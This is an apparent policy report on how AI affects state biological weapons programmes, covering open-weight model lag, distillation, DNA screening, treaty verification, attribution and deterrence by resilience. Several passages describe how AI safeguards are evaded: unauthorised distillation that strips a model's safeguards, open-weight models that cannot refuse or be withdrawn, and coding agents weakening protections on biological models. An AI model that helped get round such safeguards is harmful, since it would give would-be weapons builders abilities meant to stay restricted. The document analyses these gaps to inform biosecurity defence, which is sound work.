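Excluding scientists can also make their work harder to observe. A scientist who cannot use Claude will probably use another model, and if it runs on the institute's own computers, no AI company will see the work. Tighter limits could therefore deprive governments of the early warnings that Anthropic thinks companies can provide. Intelligence agencies might prefer that a suspected scientist use a weak American model rather than a strong one they cannot observe.

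### What anyone can download

Open-weight models make all these checks easier to avoid. After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot see users' questions, refuse them or withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that publication is therefore irreversible, so any safety decision has to come beforehand. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions it was asked.

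The best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have had private models at the same level earlier.

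Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so general benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

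Nobody appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology alone. SecureBio puts closed models about four months ahead, but it does not say that the figure is specific to biology. The closest measurement dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A gap in points cannot be converted into months, and all these models are now out of date. Still, the result gives no reason to think that open-weight models lag much further behind in biology than in other subjects.

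Governments can also use the largest open-weight models more easily than individuals can, because these models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best performance available up to a year earlier. A person working alone may therefore be as much as a year behind the best models, while a state laboratory with a modest computing budget is about three months behind.

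China hardly depends on American models, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and the government could ask those companies for help. Scientists in Russia, Iran and North Korea can download these open-weight models too.

### Copying and theft

A company can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has found and disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven laboratories in China. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, because better general reasoning helps with almost every subject. The original model's safeguards did not carry over. If these findings are right, blocking questions about biology will not stop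 others from copying much of the model's biological ability.

How far Chinese models depend on distillation is disputed. Anthropic names Moonshot as one of the companies that used Claude's answers as training data. According to 佘 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot has said that its earlier Kimi K3 model improved because of an original design, not copying. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version, and both could be partly right, since an inventive company can also copy. The dispute matters less for weapons than for business, because even if every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, anyone could still download Ergo, which is only six months behind.

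Stealing the weights would give a government the model with no delay and no outside supervision. A lone amateur has little chance of stealing weights from a leading AI company, but a foreign intelligence service is the most capable thief the company will face. Good security still forces that service to spend time and money and to risk discovery. It also protects models that the company has not released, for which there may be no substitute. But stealing a general-purpose model that is already on sale would put the thief only a few months ahead of people who waited for a comparable free model.

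### What a delay of months is worth

Suppose a weapons programme gets every improvement in AI three months late, while an otherwise identical rival gets each one at once. Three months after the rival finishes, the late programme will have had all the same tools for just as long, plus an extra three months at the beginning to work with older tools. So the late programme finishes at most three months after the rival.

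The delay can be shorter still. In an invented example, a team with the newest models completes work at a rate of 1 unit a year today, and better AI adds 0.4 to that rate each year. After *t* years it has completed *t* + 0.2*t*² units, or 10 units after five years. A team three months behind starts at a rate of 0.9 and has completed 0.9*t* + 0.2*t*² units. It reaches 10 units after about 5.17 years, a delay of roughly nine weeks. With a lag of nine months, the delay would be a little over six months.

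In this model, AI is the main influence on the pace of work. If laboratory experiments take up most of the programme's time, as they often do in biology, late access to AI matters even less. Righetti expects most amateurs to give up quickly, so a delay of a few months may stop many of them, but a government that has kept a programme going for ten years can wait that long.

A short delay is more useful to defenders, if they use it. When tests show that a new closed model has a worrying ability, governments can expect a free model to have it a few months later. That may be enough time to warn DNA suppliers, or for vetted scientists to look for countermeasures using the closed model, as OpenAI hopes its biodefence partners will. It is too little time to build a vaccine factory or, usually, to pass a law.

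SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if people can freely download capable models that rarely refuse requests. This seems roughly right for a patient government but too pessimistic for everyone else, because safeguards keep the newest abilities away from most people for at least a few months and help companies notice some suspicious users. The argument would also be weaker if a company restricted its most capable biological model to vetted users and open-weight developers took years to match it. So far, open-weight developers have usually caught up within months, at least in general ability.

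### Biological data and DNA orders

Some of the biological data used to train AI models may be more dangerous than the rest. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on such sensitive data, Axios reported. According to Bettelheim and Owens, they are mainly concerned about data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Developers could leave such data out of their training sets, and the institutes that hold it could share it only with approved researchers.

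Withholding data might hinder a government more than a refusal does, because it would have to do the missing experiments itself. An individual could not do them at all. A rich programme with its own collection of pathogens could produce some of the data, perhaps only after years of work, while a poor one might never manage it. The controls would have to cover new data, because data that is already public cannot be recalled. Leaving data out of a model that anyone can download is also less effective than it sounds. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding assistants are making safeguards on biological models more fragile. Omitting data may therefore slow or deter people without reliably stopping them.

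Data controls also hinder researchers who want the same information to track epidemics or design vaccines. The scientists least likely to receive approval are probably those in poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin.

DNA screening applies when a design on a computer is turned into physical DNA. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and careful companies check both the sequence and the customer. The practice began after researchers made poliovirus chemically in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Most systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, argues that screening technology has to improve because AI now helps scientists create sequences unlike any in nature.

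Screening is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a government can buy its own equipment, use a domestic supplier or order through a reputable institute. It may also already have natural samples, and so not need to order anything suspicious. Screening would mainly hinder a small programme in a country without its own suppliers. Even then, a foreign company would have to recognise that an order from a national health laboratory was not for health research.

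### What the law requires

Most of these barriers are voluntary. In the table, a requirement is one that binds private companies or researchers in late 2026.

| Measure | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks on powerful general-purpose models | No federal requirement; California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Required for models that pose "systemic risk" | Security assessment for public services that could influence opinion |
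| Vetting users of biological abilities | Not required | Not required | No rule specific to biology |
| Protecting model weights | No federal requirement; the California plan must cover unreleased weights | Adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk | General cybersecurity rules |
| Controlling biological data | Limits on sending Americans' bulk genetic data to certain countries | Privacy law covers human genetic data | Limits on sending human genetic data abroad |
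| Screening DNA orders | Not required | Not required; the European Commission proposed it in December 2025 | Not required |

The EU imposes the broadest duties on AI developers. *BioTIER* (2026), the academic paper behind SecureBio's test, notes that the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. It does not specify which biological questions to refuse or which countries to serve.

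California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Consulting US federal officials about risks was still voluntary for AI companies in September, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told them that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Regional limits on access to AI are largely company policy, although US sanctions restrict business with Iran and North Korea. The data laws in the table mostly protect people's privacy or a country's genetic resources and do little to control information about pathogens.

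When the policy blog The Counterfactual reviewed the subject in 2026, no country legally required DNA companies to screen their orders. The US government had come closest in 2024, when it made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order paused that scheme in May 2025, and the government had not replaced it. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action by the spring, and the bill does not appear to have become law since. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

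Even strict laws of this kind would bind companies more than governments. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's rules on generative AI exempt research institutions that do not offer a service to the public, and this exemption would cover most laboratories where a government might hide weapons work.

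## Can a secret programme be detected or deterred?

Since controls on AI and biology mostly bind companies, a determined government can probably get what it needs for a weapons programme. Other governments can still try to find the programme or persuade its leaders that using the weapons would be a mistake.

### The inspectors the treaty never got

The parties to the BWC have made only one serious attempt to give it inspectors, through a legally binding protocol they began negotiating in the 1990s. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, ending seven years of talks, according to Responsible Statecraft. US officials argued that the inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching a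 determined cheat.

States that cheat would be hard to catch. Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and check whether any is missing, but living organisms multiply, so a count may soon be out of date. An article published by MP-IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, mentions doubts that such accounting would work in biology. It adds that routine inspections may be technically possible, but that nobody knows how much the treaty's parties would pay for them. The treaty's budget for 2023 was $2.1 million.

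Inspections could be useful even if they missed some cheats. A government expecting visitors has to keep its story consistent, and each visit gives a worried employee a chance to talk. The American objection was a stronger argument against that draft than against inspections in general.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification among its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remaining text covers the hardest disputes, including trade restrictions on biological equipment and whether verification measures could be legally binding, so the percentage overstates how close the group is to success. All the agreed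 text is provisional, and if the report fails, no government has to stand by its concessions. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving it five days to finish its work. UN secretary-general António Guterres warned delegates in a video message that advances in AI make biological weapons more likely to spread, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

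Even complete success in December would not start inspections. Under one idea in the draft report, another working group would develop verification measures. The parties would also create a scientific advisory body, which might be useful sooner because the treaty has no permanent way to assess developments such as AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cautions that new bodies will matter only if governments give them money, expertise and political support.

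### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international campaign to enforce the BWC, using an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the US government had shown little interest in verification since 2001. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, welcomed the proposal that week, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*.

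The White House published no plan to go with the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the treaty meetings that December and instead held a lunchtime event. There, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI might help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He turned to verification only at the end, and did not connect it with AI. The US government does not appear to have published a design since then.

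*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advises other governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. That was sensible because few details were available. But in August 2026 the American delegation itself questioned the words "legally-binding" in the working group's text on verification, which suggests that the opening is narrow.

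AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, but it could help them collect, compare and interpret information. This would be an improvement, because more than 100 governments submit declarations and the treaty's tiny staff could hardly compare them all with the scientific literature by hand.

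Finding a secret programme this way would be much harder. Software might examine 10,000 laboratories, of which 10 do weapons work. If it flagged nine of those 10 and only 2% of the others, it would flag about 209 laboratories, and 96% of them would be doing no weapons work. Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the BWC has no inspectors.

The governments would also have to trust whoever built and ran the system. Neither Russia nor the United States would be likely to accept an accusation based on the output of a rival country's model.

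Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI for biological weapons as disconnected from reality. There is much support for his view in the history of BWC verification since 2001. But governments negotiated the BWC itself during the Cold War, when they trusted one another even less.

### How outsiders found past programmes

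Without treaty inspectors, governments have relied on other sources.

| Programme | Early signs | What gave outsiders a detailed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Intelligence reports, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 | Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 and Ken Alibek's departure in 1992 |
| Iraq | Intelligence reports before the 1991 Gulf War | UN inspections from 1991 and a defection in 1995 |
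| South Africa | Concerns that Britain and the United States had raised by 1994 | A criminal investigation in 1997 and truth commission hearings in 1998 |

The accident at Sverdlovsk drew attention to one Soviet site but revealed little about the rest of the programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had been directly downwind of the military site.

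UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any BWC inspector is likely to get, because Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept them. Iraq still denied for four years that it had produced biological agents. It admitted this in July 1995, after the inspectors had shown that it could not account for some of its purchases. It admitted that it had also filled bombs and warheads with the agents only after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August.

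In South Africa, police arrested Wouter Basson on drugs charges in January 1997, and investigators then found trunks full of documents about Project Coast, but the programme was over by that time.

Outsiders learned the details of these three programmes 12 to 18 years after their governments had started or restarted them. Intelligence agencies suspected all three earlier, but suspecting a programme was much easier than learning its details, and a similar suspicion about Iraq in 2003 was wrong.

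### Would a smaller team stay hidden?

If AI lets a programme manage with fewer scientists, fewer people could defect. But few members of past programmes defected. Biopreparat eventually had about 30,000 people, and 16 years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. If its workforce averaged 15,000 over that period, it produced one senior defector in 240,000 person-years. At the same rate, a team of 50 that operated for ten years would have about a 0.2% chance of producing one, and a team of 100 would have about a 0.4% chance.

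The calculation is crude, since Soviet scientists found it exceptionally hard to leave their country. But it suggests that waiting for a defector is a poor way to find a small programme, with or without AI. AI would mainly make large programmes harder to find.

A smaller team would also be more vulnerable to defection, because each member would know more and a single defector could reveal almost everything. If the scientists used a foreign company's model, its records might expose them. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Google, like Anthropic, has reported misuse of this kind, including one user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Both companies published what they found, but most warning signs are too weak to publish. RAND therefore wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool them, because, as ScholarPeer explains, signs that look like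 noise to each organisation may form a pattern when combined.

### Punishment requires a culprit

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate against an attacker, so it depends on attribution, or working out who was responsible. The source of a nuclear missile would usually be obvious, whereas a disease might spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* concludes that this difficulty makes deterrence by punishment inapplicable to biological weapons. That seems too strong, because even a small chance of being caught might deter a leader if the punishment were severe enough.

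According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, investigators need early samples of the agent, a clear account of how it spread, and reference material to compare it with. AI can help with the comparison because laboratories that alter DNA have their own habits, which can leave recognisable patterns. In a 2020 competition, software identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of the engineered DNA sequences it examined.

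The software was choosing only among laboratories whose work was in its training data. Institutes that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections used to train such tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the datasets would need to be ten to a hundred times larger. The software was also wrong nearly one time in five, so it is accurate enough to give investigators a lead but not to justify a military response.

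The United States has funded attribution research for decades but has not turned it into a reliable national service. The defence department now promises to use AI-enabled attribution against governments and terrorists, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters suggests that much work remains. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its suspect, although he worked in a US government laboratory.

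Other governments would have to believe the result too. After the false claims about Iraq in 2003, many would want more than an American intelligence assessment. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack under a mechanism that dates from 1987. Secretaries-general have used it three times, always for chemical weapons. The mechanism has no permanent technical team for biological attacks. It would also be little help in finding a hidden programme, because it exists to investigate the use of weapons.

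An attacker may not need perfect deniability. If the evidence is strong but incomplete, some of the victim's allies may refuse to join sanctions or a military response. Better attribution would therefore require evidence that governments can share with one another, but intelligence agencies are often reluctant to release it.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their alternative "deterrence by resilience". It aims to reduce the damage from an attack so much that a hostile government gains little by launching one. Health authorities detect the outbreak early, hospitals and manufacturers respond quickly, and the country recovers. This reduces the attacker's gain even if nobody ever identifies the attacker.

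Their report recommends nationwide monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, hospitals that are always ready to run clinical trials, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories. The reserve would resemble an American arrangement in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies. Parthemore and Weber (2021) had already argued for deterrence by denial in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. The term usually means stopping an enemy from getting a weapon or achieving its aims with it. The two ideas overlap, since a country that contains an outbreak quickly also denies the attacker its aim, but the newer report puts more emphasis on recovery.

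A simple model shows how punishment and resilience work together. Let *B* be the value to a leader of a successful attack and *s* the chance that it succeeds. Let *K* be the harm that the disease does to the leader's own side, *p* the chance that other governments identify the attacker, and *C* the cost of their punishment. Attacking is worthwhile if

*sB* > *K* + *pC*.

The table uses invented values, with *B* at 100 and *C* at 400.

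| Situation | Chance of success | Harm to the attacker's own side | Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of identification is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side well prepared | 50% | 20 | 7.5% |
| Attacker has protected its own people | 50% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Victim is resilient | 20% | 20 | Never worthwhile |
| Both | 20% | 0 | 5% |

In this model, resilience makes up for weak attribution. To deter a well-protected attacker, a poorly prepared victim has to persuade it that the chance of being caught is at least 12.5%. For a resilient victim, the threshold is only 5%.

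The model also supports the common objection that a government has less reason to hold back if it expects to protect its own people. In the last row of the table, resilience alone does not deter such a government. But this protection is harder to achieve than to plan. Vaccinating a whole country is much harder than vaccinating an army, and a contagious agent may change as it spreads. A pandemic would also hurt an attacker that depends on foreign trade. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

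Deterrence also requires hostile leaders to believe that the victim is resilient. The US government has recently given them reasons to doubt this. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, although a court ordered it to restore some of the money. The United States has also left the World Health Organization.

Resilience against epidemics does nothing to stop a poisoning, because an assassin needs to kill only one person. It also does more to discourage a government from using a weapon than from developing one. Leaders might keep a programme in reserve for years, risking an accident throughout. But better monitoring and faster vaccines would help against an accidental release or a natural pandemic as well as an attack. This is the best argument for resilience, since the money would not be wasted if the suspected programmes did not exist.

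### Faster vaccines

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) made AI one of its technology priorities. The commission wants AI to help with disease surveillance, diagnosis, medical treatments and attribution.

AI may help vaccine developers less than its speed at design suggests. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled on a design for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after months of trials. AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. AI could save more time by improving trials or manufacturing, or by helping to develop prototype vaccines before an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend preparing prototypes against the most worrying virus families.

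Having to test what AI designs slows both attackers and defenders. But a secret programme can spend years developing a weapon before an attack, while vaccine developers may have only weeks once an outbreak starts. AI therefore helps defenders most if they use it before they know what they will face.

### RAND's nine layers

RAND found that states are harder to block than lone attackers but easier to deter, and its nine defences against AI-enabled attacks start from that finding. According to Axios and ScholarPeer, the defences fall into four groups.

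| Group | Example | Why other countries matter |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information | Reserving the most sensitive biological data for approved scientists | A foreign institute could publish the same data |
| Disrupting access to materials | Making it harder to obtain what a weapon requires | Foreign suppliers could sell the same materials |
| Detecting misuse | Combining warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and agencies | Some of the warning signs may appear abroad |
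| Deterring attackers | Preparing the health system for an outbreak | Allies can help to identify and punish an attacker |

RAND found that several of the defences it considered weaken if the United States acts alone. The last column of the table suggests why. A country can still prepare its own hospitals without foreign agreement. The measures on information and materials would mostly delay a state programme, so defence has to rely more on the other two groups of measures.

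ScholarPeer reports that the hardest defences would take more than four years to build. AI will have changed a lot by then, so a measure designed around today's models could be out of date before it is ready. Better hospitals and disease monitoring are safer investments because they do not depend on predicting what AI will be able to do.

RAND focuses on preventing a weapon's release, while the Harvard report also covers the aftermath. Both treat health preparedness as a deterrent. RAND's Guerra told Axios that governments could make up for restrictions on data by paying for large new collections and reserving only the most dangerous parts for approved scientists.

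### When defence looks like attack

When one country prepares to defend itself against an attack, a rival may see the preparations as a threat and respond in a way that seems to justify the first country's fears. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in NTI's September 2026 post that this could happen with AI and biology. If American leaders talk about gaining superiority in AI and excluding China, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States could also want biological weapons. Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have concluded this.

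Some measures meant to increase resilience could add to the problem. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a national institute that would use advanced AI for "continuous threat characterization", which means studying what possible biological threats could do. Its purpose would be defensive, but if China announced an institute like this, American analysts would probably ask what else it was for, and a future compliance report might well mention it.

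Site visits do not always settle suspicions about a secret programme. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. By his own account, he came home convinced that the United States had no offensive programme, but his superiors wanted a report concluding that it did. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

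Governments can reduce suspicion by choosing defences that are of little use to an attacker. Masks, better ventilation and spare hospital beds protect people without teaching anyone how to make a weapon. Research on new threats is much more ambiguous, so governments that pay for it have more reason to explain it publicly and invite foreign scientists to examine it.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They could use it to ask about a worrying biological result. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend a separate dialogue with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to past talks on nuclear terrorism. Terrorism is a good subject to start with, because both governments fear it and neither would have to admit anything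 about its own laboratories.

Russia will be harder to reassure and harder to believe. In the BWC working group, it wants the parties to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad, which fits its long-standing accusations against the United States. The United States could offer to declare more about the foreign laboratories it supports in return for visits to Sergiyev Posad, but neither government has shown much interest in such a deal.
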